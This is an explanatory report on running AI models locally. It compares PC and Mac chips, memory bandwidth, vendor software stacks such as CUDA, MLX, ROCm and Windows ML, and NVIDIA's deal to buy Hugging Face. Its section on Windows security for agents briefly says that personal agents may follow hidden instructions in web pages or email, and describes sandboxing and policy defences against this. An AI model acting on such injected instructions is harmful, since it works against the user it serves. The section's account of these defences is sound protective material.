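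Neither company gave a release date for the PC chips. Allan (2026), in *Intel CPU with integrated Nvidia RTX GPU rumored to arrive*, reports a rumour that the first, codenamed Serpent Lake, could appear at the CES trade show in early 2028. Such a chip would run x86 programs and anti-cheat drivers without translation, which would solve the main problem of RTX Spark laptops. NVIDIA would then have its graphics in both Arm and x86 PCs and could do well whichever type Windows users prefer.

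The agreement does not establish whether the chips will run large models well. That depends on the memory bus, which neither company has described. A chip with RTX graphics and a 128-bit bus would process prompts quickly but generate text slowly, and a chip designed mainly for gaming laptops might well be built that way.

Intel's datacentre AI business is small. It missed a sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi accelerators in 2024 and then cancelled the intended successor. In October 2025 it announced Crescent Island, a datacentre graphics processor for running models, with customer samples due in the second half of 2026. Crescent Island uses a later version of Panther Lake's graphics design and 160 GB of LPDDR5X, a type of memory also used in laptops. Intel said it was developing and testing the chip's software on its Arc Pro cards. NVIDIA makes a similar argument for the DGX Spark,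 that developers can start on a PC and move to a datacentre chip with the same software, but Intel has far fewer datacentre customers.

### Qualcomm: the loss of Windows on Arm

Qualcomm's second generation of PC chips, the Snapdragon X2 series, reached laptops in 2026. Qualcomm rates the NPU at 80 TOPS, up from 45 in the Snapdragon X Elite and twice Microsoft's minimum for a Copilot+ PC. The top model, the X2 Elite Extreme, has a 192-bit memory bus with 228 GB/s of bandwidth, about 70% more than the X Elite and 11% less than AMD's Strix Halo. Most of the other X2 chips have 152 GB/s.

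The extra bandwidth should help with text generation, but software could waste much of it. When Cheng and Lai ran a 4-billion-parameter model on the X Elite's NPU, it generated 14 tokens a second. The X Elite reads memory at about 135 GB/s, which should allow more than 30 tokens a second even with the model stored at 8 bits per parameter, or about 4 GB. If the X2's software is equally far from the limit, a faster bus won't help much, although the larger NPU should still process prompts faster.

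By then Qualcomm had a rival in the market for Windows PCs with Arm chips, which it had dominated almost alone for nine years. NVIDIA was in this market before Qualcomm, as 권 recounts. Microsoft's first Arm computer, the Surface RT of 2012, used an NVIDIA Tegra 3 chip and failed because it couldn't run existing Windows programs. Microsoft tried again with Qualcomm, and PCs with a Snapdragon phone chip went on sale at the end of 2017. The two companies then spent years on the emulation software that lets Arm PCs run x86 programs. Qualcomm also designed its own CPU cores, based on technology from Nuvia, a start-up it bought in 2021.

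권 argues that NVIDIA can now use the results of the compatibility work at little risk, since much of it is done. Qualcomm's chips compete well on battery life, CPU speed and NPU speed, but they have been weak in games, where NVIDIA is strongest. Arm, which owns the instruction set that both companies use, also supports RTX Spark. NVIDIA's chip uses CPU cores designed by Arm, while Qualcomm designs its own and has been in a legal dispute with Arm since 2022.

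NVIDIA's arrival may also help Qualcomm, because it gives software makers a stronger reason to release Arm versions of their programs, which will also run on Snapdragon PCs. Snapdragon laptops don't need the large graphics processor and memory that make RTX Spark laptops expensive, so Qualcomm could keep the market for thin office laptops with long battery life and leave the more expensive machines to NVIDIA. But Qualcomm can no longer count on being Microsoft's only choice for Arm PCs, which was a large part of its appeal in 2024.

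In October 2025 Qualcomm also announced two datacentre accelerators for running AI models, the AI200 for 2026 and the AI250 for 2027. Both are based on the NPU design in its phone and PC chips, whereas the other makers rely on graphics processors in the datacentre. An AI200 card holds 768 GB of LPDDR memory, which is slower than high-bandwidth memory but provides capacity at a lower cost. Intel's Crescent Island and the large PC chips make a similar trade-off.

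### The top chips side by side

No published test covers all five makers' newest chips on one model. The closest is StorageReview's set of tests for Qwen3.8 27B, which includes only NVIDIA and Intel hardware. ServeTheHome ran the same model on AMD's 495 but published the speeds as charts. The table therefore also gives the maximum speed that memory bandwidth allows for this model. Real speeds are roughly half to three-quarters of that maximum.

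AMD's 495 has the same bandwidth as the GB10 machine that generated 11.0 tokens a second in StorageReview's tests, so it probably runs at about that speed. The M5 Ultra would generate about 40 tokens a second even if it reached only the same share of its theoretical maximum speed as the Intel card. Prices are for the configurations named and aren't directly comparable, because some include a screen and battery and the amounts of memory differ.

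| Chip | Most memory | Bandwidth | Example price | Ceiling, Qwen3.8 27B (tokens/s) | Measured, one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Ultra | 512 GB | about 1,200 GB/s | $12,299 (Mac Studio, 256 GB) | 73 | — |
| Apple M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | from $2,499 (Mac Studio) | 37 | — |
| Intel Arc Pro B70 (graphics card) | 32 GB | 608 GB/s | $3,999.99 (Corsair desktop) | 37 | 19.8 |
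| NVIDIA RTX Spark (N1X) | 128 GB | 300 GB/s | $5,999.99 (Surface desktop, 128 GB) | 18 | 13.1 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | 192 GB | 273 GB/s | $6,799 (GMKtec desktop, 192 GB) | 17 | — |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme | 128 GB | 228 GB/s | — | 14 | — |
| Intel Core Ultra Series 3 (Panther Lake) | 96 GB of LPDDR5X | 154 GB/s | from about $2,050 (Dell XPS 14) | 9 | — |

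## Software tied to one maker's chips: CUDA, MLX, ROCm and others

In StorageReview's tests of Qwen3.8 27B, the RTX Spark machines reached about 72% of the speed their memory allows, while the desktop with Intel's Arc card reached only 54%. Software probably accounts for much of that gap. Each chip maker writes its own programs for running models on its chips, and a developer who has built on one maker's programs usually has to do extra work to switch to another's.

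### From a model file to the chip

A downloaded model contains no instructions for any particular chip, so several layers of software have to supply them.

The lowest layer is made of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the graphics processor, such as multiplying a matrix of 4-bit weights by a matrix of 16-bit values. Makers collect kernels in libraries, with separate versions for different chips, number formats and matrix sizes, because the fastest way to multiply two matrices depends on the chip's caches and registers. A compiler translates the kernels into the chip's own instructions. Some compilers also process a whole model and merge neighbouring steps, so the chip writes fewer intermediate results to memory. Above these, the inference runtime loads the weights, reserves memory for the KV cache, calls the kernels in order and groups requests that arrive together.

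A gap in any layer can stop a model from running on hardware that is fast enough for it. In *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo*, a developer reports hitting several while installing vLLM in October 2025. On the DGX Spark, the developer's own build failed because the compiler had no entry for the new chip. NVIDIA's ready-made container worked, but its copy of vLLM was too old for the model the developer wanted, so the developer built a newer version inside the container.

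Strix Halo had more problems. Models in 8-bit floating point hung after a warning that vLLM had no tuning file for its graphics processor. Dense models ran in AWQ, a common 4-bit format, but mixture-of-experts models didn't, because in that format they need a set of kernels called Marlin, which wasn't available for AMD's software.

### What each maker supplies

| Maker | Main software for running models | Client hardware it supports | Operating systems on PCs |
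|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | CUDA, TensorRT-LLM, TensorRT for RTX | GeForce and RTX PRO cards, DGX Spark, RTX Spark | Windows, Linux |
| Apple | Foundation Models, Core AI, Core ML, MLX, Metal | Macs with Apple's own chips | macOS |
| AMD | ROCm | Radeon cards, graphics processors in Ryzen chips | Windows 11, Linux |
| Intel | OpenVINO | CPUs, integrated graphics, Arc cards, NPUs | Windows, Linux |
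| Qualcomm | AI Engine Direct | CPU, graphics processor and NPU in Snapdragon chips | Windows on Arm |

**NVIDIA.** CUDA, which NVIDIA introduced in 2006, is a programming language for kernels, with a compiler and a large set of libraries. TensorRT-LLM uses it to run language models. CUDA's range of libraries matters as much as its speed. On a DGX Spark, for example, cuML speeds up programs written for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, without changes to their code. cuDF does the same for pandas, which many analysts use for tables of data. NVIDIA reports that the DGX Spark ran UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, on a 250 MB dataset in four seconds.

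Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a question session with Apple engineers, describes the company's tools as layers and advises developers to choose the highest one that meets their needs. The top layer is the Foundation Models framework, which lets an app use the language model built into the operating system. That model handles at most 4,096 tokens, including both prompt and answer, which is enough to summarise an email but far too few for an agent. The framework also connects apps to Apple's datacentre model, which handles 32,000 tokens, and to models from other providers.

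A developer who wants to ship a different model inside an app uses Core AI, which Apple announced in June 2026 as the successor to Core ML. Apple now recommends Core ML mainly for older methods such as decision trees. Core AI can run a model on the CPU, the graphics processor or the Neural Engine, so Core ML is no longer the only way to use Apple's NPU. Core AI requires version 27 of Apple's operating systems. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) reports that it supports models of up to 70 billion parameters.

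MLX, an open-source framework, is the lowest and most flexible of these layers. It runs on Metal, Apple's interface for programming its graphics processors. Mac owners who run open-weight models mostly use MLX or programs built on it.

**AMD.** ROCm began in 2016 as software for scientific computing on Linux, and for years PC owners got much less from it than datacentre customers. AMD did not release a public preview of PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, for ROCm on Windows until September 2025 (*The Road to ROCm on Radeon for Windows and Linux*, 2025). AMD builds ROCm 10, released in August 2026, from one set of source code for all its graphics processors and both operating systems.

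AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) lists support for most of the recent Ryzen laptop chips, including Strix Halo and its successor Gorgon Halo, on Ubuntu Linux and Windows 11. Support still looks more limited on Windows. The page has two lists of components, and the shorter one, which probably applies to Windows, omits the profiling tools and the libraries for communication between chips. When ROCm 10 came out, Windows users had to unpack it from an archive, and installers were due later that year.

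**Intel.** OpenVINO, released by Intel in 2018, converts models from PyTorch and other frameworks into Intel's own format. The developer then selects the CPU, graphics processor or NPU with a single setting. Fei and Abdelfattah used OpenVINO for their early language-model tests on Intel's NPU, and their trouble with quantized formats shows that a model can still run poorly on a processor the developer is able to select. OpenVINO is open source and also runs on other makers' CPUs, but it supports only Intel's graphics processors and NPUs.

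Qualcomm's AI Engine Direct, also known as QNN, is a lower-level toolkit with separate libraries for the CPU, the graphics processor and the NPU. To use the NPU, a developer typically quantizes the model, fixes the size of its inputs and compiles it for a particular generation of chip. The 4,096-token limit in Cheng and Lai's document-search program came from fixing the input size this way. This preparation mainly benefits prompt reading.

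### One model on an NVIDIA card

Running an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is a common task, and a model that size fits on all these machines. Javat and Kazakov ran Qwen3-8B on an RTX 5090 using TensorRT-LLM 1.1.0 and NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format for Blackwell chips.

They first needed Linux, which TensorRT-LLM requires. For Windows, NVIDIA points developers to a separate product, TensorRT for RTX.

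The next step is to get the model in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Four bits can encode only 16 values, and NVFP4 uses magnitudes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. These lie closer together near zero, where most weights are, while 4-bit integers are evenly spaced. Every group of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the size of the model to about 4.5 GB. NVIDIA says accuracy stays within 1% of an 8-bit copy. Javat and Kazakov didn't measure accuracy.

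Converting a model to NVFP4 takes far more memory than running the result. In their introduction, Javat and Kazakov report that converting the 8-billion-parameter model exceeded the card's 32 GB, but in their discussion they say this about a 70-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits, the larger model takes up 140 GB and can't fit on the card, but the smaller one takes up only 16 GB, so it is surprising that converting it would exceed 32 GB. This might be because the converter loaded the weights as 32-bit numbers, which would take 32 GB before any conversion began, but the paper gives neither the converter's settings nor its measured peak memory use.

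Users who run out of memory can do the conversion on the CPU, which takes hours for a large model, or download a copy converted by NVIDIA, though NVIDIA had converted only some models. Support for new model designs can also lag. When Javat and Kazakov wrote, TensorRT-LLM couldn't run GLM-4.7-Flash, a recent Chinese model, so they ran it in llama.cpp, which didn't support NVFP4.

The user then has to choose between TensorRT-LLM's two backends, the engines that execute the model. The newer one, based on PyTorch, is the default. In the paper's speed test, it wrote 151 tokens a second, against 93 for the older C++ engine. The C++ engine was barely faster than llama.cpp running a 16-bit copy of the model. It did produce its first token slightly sooner, by 3 milliseconds according to the paper's results table and 12 according to its introduction, but a person wouldn't notice either difference.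 A user who followed older instructions and chose the C++ engine could therefore lose nearly all the benefit of the format without getting an error message.

The widely quoted gain of 64%, from 92 to 151 tokens a second, compares llama.cpp at 16 bits with TensorRT-LLM at 4.5 bits, so it reflects a change of program as well as format. The gain is also much smaller than the reduction in data. At 16 bits, memory bandwidth limits the card to about 110 tokens a second, and llama.cpp reached more than 80% of that. At 4.5 bits the limit is nearly 400, and TensorRT-LLM reached less than 40% of it, taking 6.6 milliseconds per token when reading the weights needed only 2.5. Most of the remaining time probably went on starting many small operations, as in LMSYS's test of gpt-oss-20b on the same card.

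In NVIDIA's own test, a DGX Spark running Llama 3.1 8B with the same format and software generated 38.7 tokens a second, about 64% of that machine's limit. Software overhead matters less there because the memory is slower.

### The same task on a Mac

Apple's *Run local agentic AI on the Mac using MLX* (2026) describes three steps for running a local model on a Mac. The user first installs a package called MLX-LM with one command, then starts a server with a second command that names the model to load. Apple's example is a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about as much memory, and using it instead would only require changing the name in the command. Finally, the user enters the server's local address in the settings of an agent or another program.

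MLX collects a program's operations, runs them when the program needs a result, and chooses the kernels that suit the chip, rather than building an engine for the model in advance. On an M5, it uses the matrix units in the graphics cores automatically, so developers didn't have to change their programs to get the faster prompt reading. A user can also quantize a model on the Mac itself, where the graphics processor shares the computer's whole memory.

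The Mac offers this convenience at lower speed. At 4.5 GB per token, a laptop with the base M5 can generate at most 34 tokens a second and one with an M5 Max about 136, which is less than the RTX 5090's measured speed. Javat and Kazakov published no Mac result for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a measured comparison would need another test.

Their contrast also makes NVIDIA cards look harder to use than they are, because TensorRT-LLM is a tool for specialists. An RTX 5090 owner can install Ollama as easily as a Mac owner can, and it is usable, though slower than TensorRT-LLM. The effort described above gets the last part of the card's speed, which matters to a company serving many users but much less to someone chatting with a model at home.

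### What it costs to leave

How hard it is to switch chip makers depends on which software layer a program relies on. Many agents send requests to a model server in a format that OpenAI introduced, and MLX-LM's server accepts the same format. A developer can move such an agent from a cloud service to a Mac, or from a Mac to an NVIDIA PC, by changing the server address and model name.

Programs written in PyTorch are harder to move between chips. PyTorch has versions for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple chips, and simple code often runs on all of them, but developers discover missing or slow kernels only through testing. The developer who installed vLLM on both machines advised people who work in PyTorch to buy the DGX Spark or an ordinary NVIDIA card.

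Kernels written directly in CUDA take the most work to replace. AMD offers HIP, a language that copies CUDA's functions almost name for name. For example, the function that reserves memory is cudaMalloc in CUDA and hipMalloc in HIP. A tool called HIPIFY makes most of these replacements automatically. The translated kernel should give the right answers, but it was tuned for NVIDIA's caches and registers, so someone has to retune it for AMD's.

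Copying CUDA also gives AMD more to catch up on whenever NVIDIA adds a feature. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK release notes* list a new HIP function under the heading "CUDA parity", and its *ROCm 10.0* describes work to close gaps with NVIDIA's libraries for communication between chips. RCCL, AMD's equivalent of one of these libraries, periodically takes in code from NVIDIA's open-source original.

Models are easy to move between chips. A file in NVFP4 or Apple's .aimodel format is designed for one maker's chips, but the developer can download the original open weights again and convert them for another chip, usually in a few hours at most. The developer will find it much harder to replace months of tuning, the test results that customers rely on and the staff's experience with one set of tools.

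Core AI runs only on Apple's chips, so an app built with it needs a second version of its AI features for Windows. Apple's engineers confirmed that different apps on an iPhone can't share a model, so ten apps that each include a 4.5 GB model would need 45 GB for the models. Apple's built-in model takes up no extra storage for each app that uses it, which gives developers a reason to accept its small context window.

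### Whether CUDA code really moves from laptop to datacentre

NVIDIA markets this dependence as an advantage. On its RTX Spark product page, NVIDIA tells developers they can "Build It Here, Run It Anywhere", and its announcement with Microsoft describes a "unified stack" from Windows devices to the cloud (NVIDIA).

An RTX Spark laptop, a DGX Spark and a datacentre Blackwell chip run the same CUDA kernels, use the same libraries and accept the same NVFP4 files. A developer can find most bugs on a laptop and check that a quantized model still gives good answers before renting a larger machine. No other maker offers as close a match between its PC and datacentre chips.

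Older cards match datacentre hardware less closely. An RTX 4090 runs CUDA but lacks the Blackwell hardware that makes NVFP4 fast, so a developer who owns one can't reproduce a datacentre model's speed and may not be able to reproduce its exact number format.

A personal computer may also have less memory than a datacentre chip. A developer whose production model needs 150 GB then has to test a smaller model or a more heavily quantized copy, which may not behave like the full version.

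When a model runs on several chips, its speed depends partly on the links between them. A datacentre Blackwell chip's links can carry 36 times as much data per second as the network adapters that join two DGX Sparks. Software that splits a model across chips has to decide which results the chips exchange and how often, and the best choice for a slow link can be a poor one for a fast link. A developer can use two DGX Sparks to check that the splitting works, but not to learn how fast it will run on datacentre chips.

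When a developer moves software from a DGX Spark to a datacentre chip, the performance settings are the largest part to redo. The number of simultaneous conversations, for example, determines how much memory to reserve for the KV cache, how long users wait and what each token costs. A DGX Spark can't handle enough conversations at once for the developer to work out any of these for a datacentre chip.

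RTX Spark also runs a different operating system from most AI servers, Windows on Arm rather than Linux. NVIDIA's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* guides developers through rebuilding existing programs for Arm, and version 13.4 of the CUDA toolkit lets them do so on the device or from an x86 PC. The DGX Spark comes closer to NVIDIA's promise because it runs Linux, as the servers do.

NVIDIA's claim is true for code but misleading for performance. That is enough for many developers, because they spend most of a project's early months getting the program to work.

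### AMD's and Apple's answers

AMD now argues, much as NVIDIA does, that work done on a laptop transfers directly to a datacentre rack because ROCm 10 is one platform for both. It adds that ROCm is open source, so developers can read the code and fix faults themselves.

The shared source code is an improvement, but developers still have to compile and tune kernels separately for Strix Halo and Instinct accelerators because their GPU architectures differ. AMD's new command-line tool also uses different runtimes, running models with Lemonade on PCs and with vLLM on Instinct chips, according to *AMD ROCm 10 adds AI-native developer experience* (Gibson, 2026). NVIDIA has a similar split between TensorRT for RTX on Windows and TensorRT-LLM on Linux servers.

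AMD also advertises that AI models run 3.3 times as fast on average as with ROCm 7 on the same hardware. PC owners are unlikely to see that much improvement, because AMD credits the gain to AI-driven tuning, and its tuning tool, Hyperloom, runs on three Instinct accelerator models but not on Ryzen chips.

ROCm 10 brings some benefits to PCs. AMD now publishes tested vLLM containers for Ryzen and Radeon, which should spare users the patching that the forum developer needed in 2025. It also supports Unsloth, a popular program for fine-tuning models, on the large-memory Ryzen AI Max chips. I think the containers are the more important change, because a developer's first day with a new machine often decides whether they keep it.

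In *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* (2026), Apple promises that a few Macs on a desk can replace expensive cloud infrastructure for demanding work. MLX can split a model across several Macs, which helps when the model needs more than 512 GB of memory. The newest DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs more than 800 GB for its weights alone. Apple reports speedups of up to three times with four Macs joined by Thunderbolt cables, so about a quarter of their combined capacity is wasted even in the best case. MLX can now also spread training across several Macs, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026).

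That is a reasonable offer for a researcher or a small team, but not for a company with thousands of customers, which would eventually have to move its service to other chips. MLX has become less limiting for such a company because it has also run on NVIDIA cards under Linux since 2025. Core AI offers no such option. Apple also does not accept outside code contributions to the public collection of models it maintains for Core AI, although it accepts bug reports and requests (Apple's *Core AI Models*).

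### How many developers use each stack

The only large figure comes from NVIDIA, whose *2026 Highlights* (2026) quotes Forbes as saying that CUDA has over 4 million developers and more than 3,000 optimized applications. The developer count includes scientists, datacentre engineers and game studios as well as people who run models on PCs, and it doesn't show how many are active. In its annual report, NVIDIA tells investors that a growing number of developers makes its platform more valuable to customers. This is plausible, since each developer may write a library or answer a question that helps the next one.

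Comparable counts for MLX, ROCm, OpenVINO and Qualcomm's tools are hard to find, so the size of NVIDIA's lead on PCs is unknown. AMD regularly compares HIP with CUDA, which suggests that even NVIDIA's closest rival treats CUDA as the standard. MLX probably has more users than its number of programmers suggests. Apple's engineers say that Ollama, LM Studio and vLLM build on it, which means many Mac owners run models through MLX without writing code for it.

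## Software that runs on every maker's chips: Windows ML, llama.cpp and Hugging Face

Few companies that sell PC programs can afford to write and tune a separate version for each maker's chips. Most build on the AI layer that Microsoft includes in Windows, or on open-source programs that run on Windows, Macs and Linux, and leave the code for each chip to others.

### How Windows ML picks a processor

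Before Windows ML, Microsoft offered DirectML, which could run a model on any graphics processor that supports DirectX 12, the standard Windows graphics interface. It covered nearly every PC, but chip makers had to work within operations that Microsoft defined. Microsoft (2025) presented Windows ML in May 2025 as an evolution of DirectML that lets AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm optimise performance themselves. On 23 September, *Windows ML is generally available* (2025) declared the system ready for production use. Microsoft still maintains DirectML but puts new features into Windows ML, according to a change in its documentation that SemanticDiff displays.

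Windows ML is built on ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's open-source engine for running models in the ONNX format. Developers can convert models from PyTorch and most other frameworks to ONNX. The engine passes the work to a plug-in called an execution provider, which the chip's maker writes. The table follows the lists in Microsoft's *EP and Device* and developer guide.

| Maker | Plug-in for the graphics processor | Plug-in for the NPU |
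|---|---|---|
| AMD | MIGraphX | Vitis AI |
| Intel | OpenVINO | OpenVINO |
| NVIDIA | TensorRT for RTX | none listed |
| Qualcomm | QNN | QNN |

Most of these are the makers' own engines, packaged for Windows.

The developer of an app that blurs video-call backgrounds, for example, converts the blurring model to ONNX once and ships it with the app. On the user's PC, the app requests the plug-ins that match the hardware, and Windows downloads and registers them. The app can then select a particular device or set a preference. AMD's *Execution Providers* gives the example of a "prefer NPU" setting, which falls back to another processor if the PC has no suitable NPU. The plug-in compiles the model for the chip, and the app can save the result to avoid compiling it again.

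The plug-in runs the operations it supports, and ONNX Runtime runs the rest on the CPU. If the plug-in doesn't support a step in the middle of the model, the data has to move to the CPU and back, which can cancel much of the NPU's advantage. The developer may not notice the problem until a customer with a different laptop reports it.

Windows also updates the plug-ins automatically. A release table that Microsoft published in spring 2026 gives each plug-in its own version number, with new versions of all of them planned for May. An app can therefore run on a version its developer never tested. UL Benchmarks, which makes the Procyon speed tests, found that one version of NVIDIA's plug-in crashed when it ran ESRGAN, a model that enlarges images. On PCs with that version, UL's test program uses its own copy of the plug-in. NVIDIA fixed the fault in its release of 29 July 2026. Developers can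 avoid untested versions by shipping a specific version of the plug-in with their app, but they then have to update it themselves.

A developer who builds a chat program on Windows ML still has to find a language model, convert it and write the loop that feeds each new token back into the model. Foundry Local, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, does these jobs. It downloads the version of an open-weight model that suits the PC's processor, runs it with ONNX Runtime and, like MLX-LM's server, accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Its catalogue is far smaller than the range of models people share online.

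Microsoft also uses the Foundry Local name for a server product, Foundry Local on Azure Local, which runs models on a company's own machines. In June 2026 the server product gained support for NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 server cards and for spreading a model over several machines (NVIDIA).

### llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's Llama model on a MacBook. The program is written in C and C++ and needs little other software. It has separate sets of kernels for NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm chips. Some are tuned for one maker's chips, such as the CUDA kernels for NVIDIA and the Metal kernels for Apple, while the Vulkan kernels run on graphics processors from most makers. Volunteers wrote much of this code, and engineers at the chip makers wrote some of it.

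llama.cpp reads models from GGUF files. One file usually holds everything needed to run a model: the weights, the list of tokens, and settings such as the number of layers. It isn't compiled for any chip, so the same file works on a Mac, a Strix Halo PC or a laptop with no graphics card. The file can store different layers in different number formats. In the simplest 4-bit format, every 32 weights share one 16-bit scaling factor, which makes 144 bits for 32 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight.

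That is the same average as NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, so neither uses less memory. But Blackwell chips can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly, while llama.cpp has to unpack its 4-bit weights into a larger format first. The unpacking should mainly slow down the reading of prompts.

Many people use llama.cpp without knowing it, through apps such as Ollama and LM Studio. Ollama began as a wrapper around llama.cpp that downloads and starts a model with one command, and later added its own engine for some newer models. LM Studio does a similar job through a graphical interface, where users can search for models and see which files are likely to fit in the PC's memory. On Macs, both can also use Apple's MLX. Like Windows ML, they give the user one interface and switch to a chip maker's own software when that is faster.

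### What the portable route costs

The penalty depends on the task, as this comparison of measurements from earlier sections shows. All the rows are for gpt-oss-120b except the last, which is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Machine and task | Portable software | More specialised software | Portable speed as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strix Halo, reading at the start of a conversation | 527 tokens/s (llama.cpp with Vulkan) | 1,001 tokens/s (llama.cpp with ROCm) | 53% |
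| Strix Halo, reading after 32,768 tokens | 139 tokens/s (same) | 344 tokens/s (same) | 40% |
| Strix Halo, writing after 32,768 tokens | 36.2 tokens/s (same) | 35.3 tokens/s (same) | 103% |
| DGX Spark, writing for one user | 58.7 tokens/s (llama.cpp) | 60.7 tokens/s (vLLM) | 97% |
| DGX Spark, writing for eight users | 42.5 tokens/s in total (Ollama) | 116 to 153 tokens/s in total (vLLM) | 28 to 37% |
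| Ryzen AI 7 350, wait after a 2,048-token prompt | 8.05 s (llama.cpp, graphics only) | 2.66 s (research scheduler, graphics and NPU) | 33% |

A single user loses almost no speed while the model writes its answer, because any competent set of kernels can use most of the memory bandwidth. The DGX Spark rows give only a rough comparison, because the two programs probably ran different copies of the model.

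General code loses more speed when reading prompts, because this step depends on how well the kernels use each chip's matrix hardware, and general code uses it badly. Qualcomm's NPU is the worst case, because llama.cpp still did not use its matrix unit in mid-2026.

The gap with eight users comes from batching, which vLLM is designed for and Ollama mostly isn't. llama.cpp can also batch, so the gap isn't inherent to portable software.

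Windows ML should lose less speed than Vulkan, because each maker tunes its own plug-in. NVIDIA claims its plug-in gives the fastest AI performance on Windows PCs with RTX graphics. But Windows ML runs only on Windows, so a company that also sells a Mac version of its program needs a second solution, while llama.cpp runs on both.

Portable software sometimes has features that a chip maker's own software lacks, which is why Javat and Kazakov fell back on llama.cpp for models too large for the card or too new for TensorRT-LLM. Users often prefer to run a new open-weight model immediately rather than wait a month for it to run 20% faster.

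### Windows security functions for agents, and OpenShell

An ordinary program on a PC can usually do whatever the user can do. That is dangerous when the program is a personal agent, which may follow hidden instructions in a web page or email. In June 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA announced functions in Windows to limit the damage. NVIDIA lists them as identity, containment, policy and end-to-end security.

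Identity lets Windows tell the agent from the user, so a record can show which of them deleted a file. Containment keeps the agent away from files and programs it doesn't need. Policy lets the user, or an employer's IT department, set those limits. Microsoft had already tried a version of this in test releases of Windows in late 2025, where agents ran under their own account in a separate desktop session.

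NVIDIA's OpenShell adds a stricter layer. It puts each agent in its own sandbox, a closed environment, and checks every outgoing call against a policy before it can reach files, networks or passwords. Developers write the policy as code, keep it with the rest of their project and can change it while the agent is running. For example, an agent that needs to upload a report could be allowed to reach one server and nothing else on the internet.

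OpenShell can also route queries to a local or cloud model according to the user's privacy policy. If the policy keeps medical information on the PC, for example, the local model would draft a reply to a clinic's letter, while a stronger cloud model could look up train times. If a query with personal details has to go to the cloud, OpenShell can disguise them first. This is useful but hard to do perfectly, since a letter about a rare illness in a small town can identify someone even without a name.

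It is less clear how well all this works on PCs with other makers' chips. NVIDIA released OpenShell as open source under the Apache 2.0 licence and describes it as independent of the model. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that people use on every make of PC, now includes it. Nothing in the design obviously excludes AMD, Intel or Qualcomm machines, since checking a policy doesn't need a graphics processor and the security functions belong to Windows rather than to a chip. But the only Windows machines that NVIDIA named as running OpenShell in June were RTX Spark PCs and the DGX Station, and it didn't promise support for rivals' PCs in its announcement with Microsoft or its developer post.

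The routing would help less on most of those PCs anyway. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold only a small model, so its user would have to accept weaker answers or send more work to the cloud. A 128 GB machine would have this problem less often.

### Hugging Face's place in local AI

Most people who run open-weight models get them from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, datasets and small applications. A company such as Alibaba or OpenAI uploads the original weights. Volunteers then convert them to GGUF, MLX and other formats, often within hours, and publish the converted copies there. llama.cpp can download GGUF files directly from the site, and LM Studio users can search the site from inside the program. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, an open-source library that many developers use to load and train models.

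In February 2026, Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face. The team kept control over the technical direction of llama.cpp, and Hugging Face took on the cost of supporting it. This made Hugging Face still more important to local AI, because the company that distributes the model files now also includes the main developers of the most widely used portable runtime.

### The terms of NVIDIA's agreement

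On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. About $11.9 billion of this goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is equity to retain employees. The deal was signed the day before the announcement, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

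In early December, NVIDIA still expected to close the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approved. Huang left as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the changes had not derailed the plan (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026)).

NVIDIA promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, keep supporting different clouds and chips, and not require NVIDIA hardware for building on the site or deploying models through it. By Huang's count, the platform has more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies.

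### Why NVIDIA wants it

Huang argues that open-weight models let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training it from scratch, and that NVIDIA can make Hugging Face more reliable and improve its tools for testing and running models. NVIDIA is already the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Huang adds that Delangue made the approach.

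NVIDIA is paying roughly 86 times Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million a year (Fortune, 2026), which makes sense only if it expects to gain something beyond those sales. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) connects the deal to the large customers that are designing their own AI chips. Google, for example, can run its models on chips it designed itself, but a hospital or bank that uses an open-weight model has to buy or rent hardware, usually NVIDIA's. *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) similarly argues that a healthy supply of open models keeps customers on NVIDIA's hardware.

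This is a good reason to keep the site open, since closing it would drive away the developers NVIDIA is paying for, but also a reason to steer them gently towards NVIDIA.

### What developers and analysts object to

Jon Peddie Research's concern is that NVIDIA could gain an advantage without shutting out AMD or Intel, by making its own path from finding a model to running it work exceptionally well. Huang's promises would still allow a page to offer an NVFP4 copy with one click, next to a GGUF file that someone converted a week later.

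Some developers object to Hugging Face losing its neutrality. In *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face*, NitrAI calls the sale unsettling, having valued the site as a place to test a model on any chip without being pushed towards one company's software. Hugging Face had earlier refused a $500 million investment from NVIDIA to stay neutral, according to Parsers VC's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid*.

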